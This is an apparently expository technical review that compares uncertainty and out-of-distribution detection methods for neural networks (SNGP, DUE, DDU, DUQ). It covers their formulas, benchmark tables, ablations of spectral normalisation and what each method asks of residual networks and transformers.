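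With many classes, a separate matrix for each would take a lot of memory and computation, so they use one matrix for all, with p_i set to the largest class probability. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on those of the separate classes, although they describe it as an upper bound. The largest probability always gives the largest factor p(1 − p), and so the highest precision and the smallest variance. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 give factors of 0.09, 0.065 and 0.029.

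**Rescaling the logits.** Finally, SNGP combines each logit m with its variance v:

m / √(1 + λv), with λ = π/8

This "mean-field" formula approximates the average prediction over all plausible values of β. For logits of 4 and 0, the confidence is 0.98 with no variance, 0.97 with a variance of 1, and 0.65 with a variance of 100. The kernel's amplitude scales all the variances, so it strongly affects the probabilities. The conference version of SNGP instead drew ten random sets of logits and averaged their softmax outputs. Neither approach needs a second pass through the network, and Liu and colleagues report that the two perform similarly.

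With the shared matrix, the rescaling divides all of an input's logits by the same number, so it never changes the predicted class. The journal paper's main experiments use one minus the largest resulting probability as the uncertainty score.

The conference paper used a different score, the Dempster–Shafer metric, which equals K / (K + Σ_k exp(m_k)) for K classes with logits m_k. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the pairs (5, 0) and (1, −4) both give a confidence of 0.993. Their Dempster–Shafer scores are 0.01 and 0.42, because the exponentials of the second pair have a much smaller sum. For SNGP trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, this score gave an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.960 for softmax confidence.

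### Why a uniform prediction far from the data?

Far from the training data, an exact Gaussian process has a mean near 0 for every class, so its prediction is close to uniform. Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's prediction also approaches uniform if the features preserve distances. Their proof assumes that the kernel falls to zero with distance, which is true of the RBF kernel but not of the finite set of cosines SNGP uses to approximate it.

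They also argue that a uniform prediction is the right one. Their argument is the game against nature from the earlier discussion of distance awareness, and its conclusion depends on the game's scoring rule and the moves allowed to nature.

Liu and colleagues require a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities. Researchers often judge probabilities by calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but this isn't sufficient because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. For example, on ten equally common classes, a model that gives every image a probability of 10% for each class is perfectly calibrated, since it is right 10% of the time.

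One example is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the true class is y, it equals

1 + Σ_k p_k² − 2p_y

The training data constrain the labels inside the training domain. Outside it, the argument assumes that nature is an adversary that can choose any label after seeing the prediction. The adversary picks the class with the lowest predicted probability, which minimises p_y.

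The uniform prediction minimises the worst-case loss because it has the lowest possible sum of squares and the highest possible minimum probability. With ten classes, this loss is 0.9. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly has a loss of only 0.01 if the true class is "cat", but 1.79 if it is anything else. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a broad family of scoring rules that includes the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers.

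Their proof treats each input as either inside or outside the domain, so it supports trusting the classifier inside and predicting uniformly outside, but it doesn't quite support the blend they recommend for doubtful cases. In the earlier example, the classifier gave "cat" a probability of 0.9, the image had a 0.7 probability of being in the domain, and the blend gave "cat" 0.66. But an adversary who knows the prediction would never label such an image a cat, so the worst case adds nothing to "cat", and the prediction that minimises the expected Brier loss gives it 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The difference is small, and both predictions depend on the probability that the image is in the domain.

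The step from needing this probability to needing a distance is informal, as noted earlier. The distance also has to be judged against how much the features of each class typically vary. If the features of one class typically vary by 10 units and those of another by 0.1, an input one unit from the nearest training example is ordinary for the first class and very unusual for the second.

Liu and colleagues also restrict the argument to classes that are clearly distinct in meaning. Their example is a cancer model applied to a different type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment. For related classes, such as trucks and pickup trucks, they accept a non-uniform prediction and leave the case out of their analysis. The argument is therefore weakest for near-OOD inputs, which include part of the CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 benchmark on which they test SNGP.

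Even where the argument applies, it concerns the predicted probabilities, not detection itself. A detector can reach an AUROC of 1 without ever making a uniform prediction if it scores every OOD input higher than every familiar one.

### DUE's inducing points

DUE keeps the Gaussian process's kernel but summarises the training set with a few inducing points, which are artificial examples in feature space. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use ten on CIFAR-10.

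Before training, DUE computes the features of 1,000 random training images and groups them into ten clusters with the k-means algorithm. It uses the cluster centres as the initial inducing points and the average distance between the features as the initial length scale.

Training then updates the inducing points and the feature extractor together. For each class, DUE also learns a mean and a covariance for the function's values at the inducing points. The objective, called the ELBO, is a lower bound on the log-probability of the training labels. It rewards predicting the labels well and penalises learned distributions that differ greatly from the Gaussian process prior.

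Suppose there is one inducing point, and the function value there has a learned variance of s. The variance at distance d from that point is then 1 − (1 − s) exp(−d²). For s = 0.1, the variance is 0.1 at the inducing point, 0.67 at distance 1 and almost 1 at distance 3. More training data can reduce s, but the variance far away stays close to 1.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues prefer inducing points to random cosines mainly because the uncertainty where there are no data then changes little as the training set grows. SNGP's random-cosine layer has a fixed number of weights, so enough data will determine all of them precisely, and its variance then shrinks everywhere, even where there are no data. The researchers showed this on a regression problem with a gap in the middle of the data. SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as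 in regions full of data. DUE, which uses inducing points, had similar uncertainty in the gap for both training sets.

It is less clear how much this matters for OOD detection. If all the variances shrink by the same factor, their order doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC of a score based on variance alone. The shrinkage does affect SNGP's rescaled probabilities, although a larger kernel amplitude can compensate. The regression experiment used the sum in the precision matrix, but SNGP also has a variant for large datasets that replaces this sum with a moving average over batches, so that the precision no longer grows with dataset size.

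On the same regression problem, Liu and colleagues found that with inducing points, the predicted mean away from the data depended on where those points lay and did not return to zero as it should. Each team's approximation looks better in its own plot, though Liu and colleagues say they didn't intend their plot to show that SNGP's approximation is better.

Ten inducing points can be enough to represent 50,000 images because training gathers each class's features into a cluster, so a point in each cluster works much like one of DUQ's centroids. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried up to 1,000 inducing points and found no significant change in accuracy or likelihood. They didn't report OOD detection in that comparison, so a sparse set of points could still give unusual in-distribution images too high a variance.

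DUE scores an image by drawing 32 sets of logits from the Gaussian process, averaging their softmax outputs and computing the entropy of the average. It processes each test image separately, so an image's score is not affected by the rest of the batch, even when the batch contains only house numbers. For regression, the score is the variance. In a test on predicting how infants respond to a treatment, deferring the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert left an error of 0.48 on the rest, compared with 0.91 when deferring 10% at random.

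### DDU's Gaussian per class

DDU leaves the softmax layer in place and adds a separate model of where the training features lie. After training, it passes the training set through the network once and computes the mean and covariance of the features for each class. These define one Gaussian distribution per class. The density of a new input's features z is

q(z) = Σ_y q(z | y) q(y)

where q(y) is the share of training images in class y. Low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The method needs no OOD data, and nothing about it changes how the output layer trains.

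Suppose a network has one feature, which averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class, and the softmax layer's logit difference is five times that feature. A typical cat, at 1, gets a confidence of 0.993. An input at 1.5 gets a higher confidence, 0.9994, even though its density is about 270,000 times lower, which indicates that it is unlike any cat in the training set.

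Because each class has its own covariance, DDU measures distance relative to how much that class normally varies in each direction. It can therefore handle classes with different spreads, unlike a kernel with one length scale. But with 640 features, each class's covariance has 205,120 distinct entries to estimate. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, fewer than the number of features, so the estimated covariance can't be inverted without an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to its diagonal.

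Mukhoti and colleagues use the density for epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax output for aleatoric uncertainty. A user checks the density first. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the softmax output means little. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

The Gaussians also give a probability for each class, so they could classify images, but these probabilities can be badly overconfident. In the example with cats and dogs, an input at 0.2 is far from both classes. The softmax layer gives "cat" a probability of 0.73, while the Gaussians give it a probability within 10⁻¹⁷ of 1. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, this happens because one Gaussian per class generally can't be both the best model for predicting labels from features, which good class probabilities require, and the best model for predicting the features themselves, which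 a good density requires.

SNGP's and DUE's scores can rise for an ambiguous digit as well as for an unfamiliar one, because each method combines both kinds of uncertainty in one prediction. Sampling from SNGP's logits could in principle separate the two, but Mukhoti and colleagues point out that this would require the covariance between classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

They tested the separation with active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses which images an expert should label next. The pool contained 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A model that mistakes ambiguity for novelty will waste its choices on ambiguous digits. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labelled images when DDU's density guided the choices, but never got much above 50% with softmax entropy. SNGP and DUQ also did clearly worse than DDU. The extreme ratio of ambiguous to clear digits was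 chosen to expose this failure, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

A density score also depends on the output layer the network was trained with. Liu and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance, which is close to DDU's density but uses one covariance for all classes, to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 was 0.891 with a plain softmax network but only 0.742 with SNGP. They suspect that the Gaussian process layer leads the network to keep background features, which add irrelevant distance. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data raised the AUROC for SNGP to 0.899.

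## Whether the regulariser itself improves detection

SNGP changes both the feature extractor and the output layer, so a good AUROC for the whole method doesn't show that preserving distances helped. Testing this requires training the same network with and without the regulariser. If the regulariser helps, a tighter constraint should help more, at least up to a point.

Most experiments on these questions date from 2020 to 2023 and use small images and networks that are small by current standards. They are useful tests of the idea, but they don't show how the methods rank against the best detectors of 2026.

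### The complete methods

For the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with each method and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five plain networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

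DDU, which uses a single network, roughly matched an ensemble of five. SNGP beat the plain network on the two near datasets but not on SVHN, and DUQ was worse than the plain network on all three. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, DDU scored 0.831, the ensemble 0.830, the plain network 0.815 and SNGP 0.789.

SNGP did better when its developers, Liu and colleagues, tested it on the same architecture. They got 0.960 for SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.947 for an ensemble of ten plain networks, whereas in the other paper SNGP scored lower than an ensemble. The results may differ because researchers usually tune their own method most carefully and because the quality of the baselines varies.

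DDU's 3.4-point lead over the plain network on SVHN comes from several changes made together. DDU scores images by feature density instead of softmax entropy, adds spectral normalisation, and alters the ResNet's activations and shortcuts. The comparison supports DDU as a whole, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from the regulariser.

### An independent comparison

Postels and colleagues reimplemented the methods in one software framework, gave them all the same backbone, and averaged over five runs. Their main text describes the backbone for CIFAR as a ResNet-50, while their appendix describes it as a ResNet-18. They obtained these AUROCs, with the training set named first:

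| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.741 | 0.756 |
| DUQ | 0.843 | 0.766 | did not converge | did not converge |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.795 | 0.686 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.809 | 0.764 |

No method does well on every test. SNGP is close to the ensemble in the first column, ten points ahead of it in the second and seven points behind it in the last. DDU comes last on both CIFAR-10 tests and first on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

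DDU's 0.663 is the most surprising figure, because Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.979 for the same pair of datasets. Weaker training explains part of the difference. The networks in this comparison had CIFAR-10 test accuracies of 86% to 91%, apart from one with extra pretraining, while those of Mukhoti and colleagues reached about 96%. Postels and colleagues list flips and brightness and contrast changes as their data augmentation, but not the random crops that are standard for CIFAR-10.

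But weaker training should hurt every method, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN the ensemble lost only four points, from 0.977 to 0.937, while DDU lost more than thirty. Postels and colleagues used public code for DUQ, SNGP and DUE but list none for DDU, so a difference in implementation is a likely cause. DDU has also worked for another team, clearly beating an ensemble on CIFAR-100 against SVHN in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*.

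Several settings may have made the other methods perform worse. Choosing every regulariser's strength by validation loss switched off DUQ's gradient penalty. It also gave SNGP and DDU a spectral norm bound of 7, looser than the 6 that SNGP's developers used and the 3 that DDU's used. The appendix lists "10 hidden dimensions" for SNGP's Gaussian process. If this means ten random cosines instead of the usual 1,024, the typical error in the estimated similarity of two distant inputs rises from about 0.03 to about 0.3.

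Postels and colleagues also tested detection of STL-10 after training on CIFAR-10. The ensemble scored 0.875 and SNGP scored 0.726, but this result means little because STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

The comparison therefore shows how much the methods' results depend on training details that a user could easily get wrong, not how well the methods perform at their best. Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still gives DDU its top rating for OOD detection, which is fair for the developers' version but less so for the version in this comparison.

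The best detector in the comparison used no distance constraint. It was a network pretrained with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell individual images apart, and it scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It was pretrained for much longer than the other networks, so the comparison is uneven. Still, a network can evidently keep enough information for detection without preserving pixel distances.

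### Recognising mistakes on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues were mainly interested in a different test, of whether the uncertainty score is higher for images the network gets wrong. They call this calibration, although it depends only on the order of the scores. Their test images were corrupted by noise, blur, fog and similar effects, but still belonged to the training classes.

Their measure is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, one sorts the predictions from most to least certain. For each fraction q of the most certain predictions, one divides their accuracy F(q) by the accuracy F_R(q) that a random order would give. With N predictions, the average ratio minus 1 is the area under the lift curve:

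AULC = (1/N) Σ_i F(q_i)/F_R(q_i) − 1

Dividing this by the AULC of a perfect order gives the rAULC, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. It is negative if the network tends to be more certain when it is wrong.

Suppose a network makes four predictions which, ranked from most to least certain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The accuracy of the first one, two, three and four predictions is 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. Random ordering gives 0.5 on average each time, so the ratios of accuracy to random accuracy are 2, 1, 1.33 and 1, and the AULC is 0.33. A perfect order, with both right answers first, has an AULC of 0.58. The rAULC is 0.33/0.58, or about 0.57.

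Besides corrupted CIFAR images, Postels and colleagues used two sets of street scenes in which the network has to label every pixel. One was a corrupted version of Cityscapes, a set of real photographs. The other, CARLA-C, came from a driving simulator in which night fell or rain grew heavier. The rAULCs were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA-C |
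|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.708 | 0.596 | 0.737 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.766 | 0.623 | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.441 | 0.339 | 0.542 | −0.038 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only deterministic method that consistently beats softmax entropy. This is true of the first three columns, but on CARLA-C the plain network was slightly ahead. Dropout and the ensemble clearly beat SNGP on both CIFAR datasets. DUQ scored 0.614 on corrupted CIFAR-10, below the plain network.

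DDU's low rAULC is weak evidence that it detects OOD inputs poorly, because rAULC and OOD detection can require opposite scores for the same input. A foggy photograph of a truck is unusual, so a novelty detector should give it a high score. If the network still recognises the truck, a good rAULC requires a low score. Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU's density to measure only novelty and used the softmax entropy to measure ambiguity, but this test used only the density.

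The scores matter to anyone who wants one number to decide when to trust a prediction. On CARLA-C, DDU's density was no better than a random ordering at finding the pixels the network had mislabelled. Postels and colleagues suggest that features contain a lot of information unrelated to whether the prediction is right, and that a score based on distance or density alone can't separate this from the relevant information. They note that SNGP, the best of the deterministic methods here, is also the only one that derives its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

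### SNGP with and without spectral normalisation

Liu and colleagues ran the most informative ablation. They trained each network with a linear output layer or a Gaussian process, and with or without spectral normalisation, ten times each. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Linear | Linear with spectral normalisation | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with spectral normalisation (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
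| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Requests outside an assistant's services | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA from unfamiliar bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On the image tasks, nearly all of SNGP's gain comes from the output layer. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process added 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and adding spectral normalisation then lowered the score by 0.4 points. Spectral normalisation seems to help on only one image task, CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it added 1.1 points to the Gaussian process version. Scores on this task varied by about 2 points between runs, so this gain could be chance.

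Some further experiments suggest that the effect of spectral normalisation isn't entirely due to chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the ablation with Monte Carlo dropout, with ensembles, and with AugMix, a data augmentation method that mixes altered copies of each image. In all three cases, adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process version raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN by 1.0 to 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it lowered the AUROC all three times, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. With a linear output layer, the effect on CIFAR-100 against SVHN ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.0.

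These numbers are most consistent with spectral normalisation giving a small benefit on CIFAR-100 and a smaller loss on CIFAR-10. AugMix had a larger effect on both. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, it raised the AUROC of the Gaussian process version without spectral normalisation from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.855 on CIFAR-100.

**What changed after 2020.** The conference version of SNGP had reported a much clearer benefit. It measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most OOD inputs with few false alarms. AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are, so its values aren't comparable with AUROCs. Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process version raised the AUPR in all four image tests:

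| Task | Gaussian process | With spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

The two papers also used different uncertainty scores, so some of the disagreement may come from how they measured detection. But the networks themselves seem to have changed. A network's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, doesn't depend on any OOD score. On CIFAR-10, this error fell from 0.029 in 2020 to 0.017 in 2022 for the version without spectral normalisation, but barely changed for SNGP (0.018 to 0.017).

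The unregularised network no longer performed worse than SNGP. The most likely explanation is that better training or tuning of the Gaussian process layer gave it most of the improvement that spectral normalisation had seemed to provide. If so, the 2020 ablation overstated the regulariser's value because it compared SNGP with a weak baseline.

Spectral normalisation gave its clearest benefit on the intent-detection task, in which the language model BERT sorts requests to a digital assistant by service. The training data cover 150 services with 150 sentences each, and the OOD inputs are requests that none of the services can handle. Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process version of BERT, which turns it into SNGP, raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and the AUPR from 0.831 to 0.880. An ensemble of ten ordinary BERT models had a slightly lower AUROC than SNGP, at 0.964.

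With a linear output layer, the evidence on this task is mixed. The AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.922, but the AUPR fell from 0.757 to 0.733 and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.4%. On DNA sequences, where the OOD inputs come from bacteria discovered after those in the training set, spectral normalisation added 1.8 points with either output layer.

These results fit the theory poorly. Spectral normalisation helped most consistently in BERT and the DNA network, where it couldn't enforce sensitivity because the constrained layers have no residual connections around them.

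Smoothness alone may explain the gain with a Gaussian process. In the earlier example with one training point, the variance was 0.63 at a feature distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. If a layer triples all distances, the same inputs end up at distances of 3 and 9, where both variances are almost exactly 1 and no longer separate the two inputs. Limiting the stretch keeps familiar inputs close enough to the training data for their variance to stay clearly below 1. This mechanism is a guess, but it fits the results on the BERT task, where the Gaussian process had a calibration error of 0.075 without spectral normalisation and 0.014 with it.

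It can't explain the gain with a linear layer on the DNA task. Accuracy also rose there, from 84.4% to 85.6%, so spectral normalisation may simply have reduced overfitting, as many other regularisers do.

Liu and colleagues also trained SNGP on ImageNet, but measured only accuracy and calibration, so the experiment provides no evidence about OOD detection. Spectral normalisation barely changed the accuracy of the Gaussian process version (76.1% with it and 76.0% without) and lowered its calibration error from 0.017 to 0.013. With a linear layer instead of the Gaussian process, it raised the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.079 on clean images, but lowered it from 0.103 to 0.074 on corrupted ones. The results show that the method can handle a thousand classes without losing accuracy.

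### The part played by residual connections

A Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation still has residual connections, and these may already prevent much of the collapse. This could explain why removing spectral normalisation alone made little difference in the CIFAR experiments.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared networks with and without residual connections on ImageNet. The OOD data were ImageNet-O, a set of images of other objects selected because an ImageNet classifier was confident about them. Softmax entropy is almost useless on such images by design:

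| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU's feature density | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.566 |

The ensemble scores here measure how much the ensemble's members disagree. In the two networks with residual connections, density beat both softmax entropy and the ensemble. In VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, density was barely better than chance. Even the best of these scores is poor, with an AUROC of 0.632, which means more than a third of the pairs are in the wrong order.

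Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar contrast on Dirty-MNIST. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped in VGG-16 and in LeNet, an older and smaller network, but were well separated in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. They take these results as support for the bi-Lipschitz constraint. But VGG-16 differs from a ResNet in many ways, including its lower accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison can't isolate the constraint's effect. Mukhoti and colleagues also acknowledge that residual connections make a network more sensitive even without spectral normalisation and may contribute to the network's good performance.

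Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effects of residual connections and spectral normalisation. They trained DUE and the Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalisation. NatPN estimates the density of the features and treats low density as a lack of evidence.

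Charpentier and colleagues started with a toy problem modelled on the two blobs of points in the DUE paper. The network without residual connections again flattened the plane, but residual connections alone largely prevented this. When they loosened the spectral norm bound, the network behaved much like one with only residual connections, and the flattening did not return.

This suggests that residual connections account for most of the benefit and that a loose bound adds little. The bounds that worked best on their validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, both far too loose for the theorem to guarantee any sensitivity. But residual connections aren't sufficient either, since the ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues had them and still mixed up dogs with cats when its training classes didn't require it to separate them.

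On real data, the constraint could improve detection for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It gave no significant improvement for CIFAR-100 or for Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue used for tumour detection. The effect also varied between OOD datasets. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that the constraint doesn't consistently improve the trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying shifted ones, and sometimes worsens it.

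Their CIFAR-100 result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, who found a small gain there and none on CIFAR-10. The two teams used different output layers, network sizes and OOD data, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But together the results make it hard to claim that the regulariser reliably helps on either dataset.

The choice of pretraining data affected detection more than the regulariser did. Charpentier and colleagues tested DUE on CIFAR-100 using a ResNet-50 pretrained on either CIFAR-100 itself or ImageNet. The average AUROC over five OOD datasets was 0.817 with CIFAR-100 pretraining and 0.902 with ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet pretraining has an unfair advantage on one of the five, STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. But it also raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.788 to 0.922, a much larger gain than spectral normalisation produced in any of Liu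 and colleagues' 2022 image tests.

### Coloured digits

In the experiments of Charpentier and colleagues, the constraint also lowered accuracy on shifted data, meaning inputs that look different from the training images but belong to the same classes. Their clearest example is a network trained on ordinary MNIST digits and tested on coloured ones.

An ordinary digit is white on black, so the red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal. The digit is coloured by setting one of these three channels to zero. Removing blue, for example, turns it yellow. The shape doesn't change, and a network that has learned to ignore colour will still classify the digit correctly.

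If a network preserves distances, its features must change when the colour of the input changes. If a digit contains 100 fully white pixels, removing one colour channel changes 100 values by 1 and moves the image by √100 = 10. With a lower bound of L₁ = 0.5, the features must then move by at least 5. This can change the prediction, because all the training digits were white and the output layer was never trained on such movements.

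Charpentier and colleagues offer this explanation for the loss of accuracy as an intuition, which they didn't test separately. They add that features irrelevant to the task can lead a network to learn spurious correlations. But colour is constant in the training digits, so it can't correlate with the labels there, and the untrained response to colour seems the better explanation in this case.

The same coloured digits also appear among the OOD data in their detection experiments on MNIST. The detector should flag a yellow 3 as unfamiliar, while in the accuracy test the classifier should recognise it as a 3. Sensitivity to colour helps detection and can hurt classification. A network could in principle do both by keeping colour in its features and ignoring it when choosing a class, but it has no examples from which to learn this.

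Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the application, as it did for the reading of 1,000. Charpentier and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy on lightly corrupted CIFAR images, which most users would want the network to classify correctly despite the corruption.

### Whether a tighter constraint helps more

If preserving distances causes better detection, one would expect the AUROC to rise as the constraint gets tighter, at least until the network becomes too rigid to classify well. Postels and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on MNIST. They varied the strength of each regulariser, rotated the test digits in steps of 20 degrees up to 180, and calculated the correlation between the strength and the rAULC:

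| Correlation | DUQ | DDU | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson (linear) | −0.83 | −0.30 | 0.58 |
| Spearman (rank) | −0.83 | −0.43 | 0.61 |

For DUQ, a larger penalty weight means a stronger constraint, so the correlation of −0.83 means that stronger penalties made the uncertainty worse. For DDU and SNGP, the hyperparameter is the spectral norm bound c, and a smaller c means a stronger constraint. Postels and colleagues describe the numbers as correlations with regularisation strength, but they don't say whether they reversed the sign for these two methods, so the direction of those correlations is unclear.

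If the correlations use c itself, SNGP's positive correlation means that tightening the constraint made its uncertainty worse, and DDU's negative correlation means that tightening helped slightly. If they use c with the sign reversed, tightening helped SNGP and slightly hurt DDU. In either case, the same regulariser has opposite effects in the two methods, and DUQ's uncertainty gets worse as regularisation gets stronger.

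Postels and colleagues summarise this as the lack of a strong correlation, but −0.83 is a strong negative correlation. They also measured how well the networks detected clothing from FashionMNIST and handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, and again found that the strength of the constraint made no clear difference to DUQ, SNGP or DDU. They had expected a relationship at least for OOD detection, which these methods were designed for, and they suspect that Euclidean distance between images is the reason they didn't find one.

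There is a simpler explanation for SNGP and DDU. The networks in this experiment had three ordinary hidden layers of 100 units, and Postels and colleagues mention no residual connections. Without residual connections, spectral normalisation can't enforce sensitivity at any value of c, so changing c only changes how smooth the network is. Even with them, the values of c they searched, from 1 to 15, would have been too large to guarantee sensitivity. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a tighter lower bound would help. It is a fairer test of DUQ, whose penalty doesn't need residual connections.

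Rotation is also an odd test of these methods, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. A network that confidently classifies it as a 9 has made a reasonable mistake that no measure of novelty would detect.

Finally, a correlation can miss an effect if the best strength is intermediate. If the AUROC were 0.90 with a weak constraint, 0.95 with a moderate one and 0.90 with a strong one, and the three strengths were equally spaced, the correlation between strength and AUROC would be zero, even though the moderate constraint would raise the AUROC by 0.05.

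## What the methods demand of the architecture and of computation

The regulariser often improves detection only slightly, so it matters how much work it takes to use. The four methods ask for different changes to a network:

| Method | Feature extractor | Output layer | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | No change | Kernels, with a weight matrix and a centroid for each class | Gradient penalty at every training step |
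| SNGP | Residual connections; spectral normalisation | Gaussian process with random cosines | Covariance matrix built in the last epoch |
| DUE | Residual connections; spectral normalisation, including batch normalisation layers | Gaussian process with inducing points | Clustering of features before training |
| DDU | Residual connections; spectral normalisation; leaky ReLUs and pooled shortcuts | Ordinary softmax | One Gaussian per class, fitted after training |

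The gradient penalty works with any architecture, which Postels and colleagues count as an advantage. Spectral normalisation needs residual connections because on its own it limits only how much a layer stretches distances. Postels and colleagues also list SNGP as limited to classification, but Liu and colleagues give formulas for regression as well.

### Convolutional networks without residual connections

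VGG-16 has 13 convolutions in a row. Giving it residual connections means adding each convolution's input to its output, which requires the two to have the same shape.

Nine of the 13 convolutions keep the number of channels, so the shortcut can add their input directly to their output. The other four increase the number of channels, so the shortcut can first pad the input with channels of zeros, which leaves all distances unchanged. Going from 256 to 512 channels, for example, takes 256 channels of zeros. The network's five pooling layers still discard information, because each keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 patch.

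Adding skip connections to VGG-16 essentially creates a new residual network. The trained VGG-16 weights would no longer give sensible predictions, because each layer would receive its usual input plus an extra signal that was absent during training.

People tend to choose a suitable architecture from the start. Postels and colleagues chose a dilated ResNet for their street scenes because its residual connections allow spectral normalisation. DUQ avoids this constraint, but its penalty doesn't guarantee sensitivity.

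Satisfying both distance bounds by construction requires the largest change to the architecture. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi remove DUQ's gradient penalty and replace its entire feature extractor with their own bi-Lipschitz network. They keep DUQ's kernels and centroids but can't reuse a standard image network.

### Residual networks

A residual network takes much less work to adapt. SNGP wraps each convolution in code that estimates its norm and rescales its weights, then replaces the last layer. DUE wraps the batch normalisation layers too.

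DDU does not change the last layer, but it changes more of the network's interior. It replaces 1×1 convolutions with pooled shortcuts, so the trained weights of those convolutions cannot be used. Someone who starts from a pretrained ResNet has to either skip this change or retrain the network to compensate for it.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also have residual connections. Each block adds its input to the output of an attention layer, which combines information across tokens, and then does the same with a small dense network. Liu and colleagues therefore present SNGP as a method for both ResNets and transformers, although two parts of a transformer don't fit the theorem.

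BERT applies layer normalisation after each residual addition. This step subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, so it maps both (1, −1) and (2, −2) to (1, −1). It can therefore give two different inputs the same output, however tightly the rest of the block is constrained.

Attention is also hard to bound through its weights. Suppose there are two tokens, each a single number, and all the weights are 1. If the first token is 0 and the second is 10, a small change in the first token changes its output by 25.5 times as much. If the second token is 100, the factor is about 2,500. The weights are the same in both cases, so limiting their size doesn't limit how much attention stretches distances. Layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens, which keeps the factor finite, but the spectral norm bound c doesn't control how large the factor can be.

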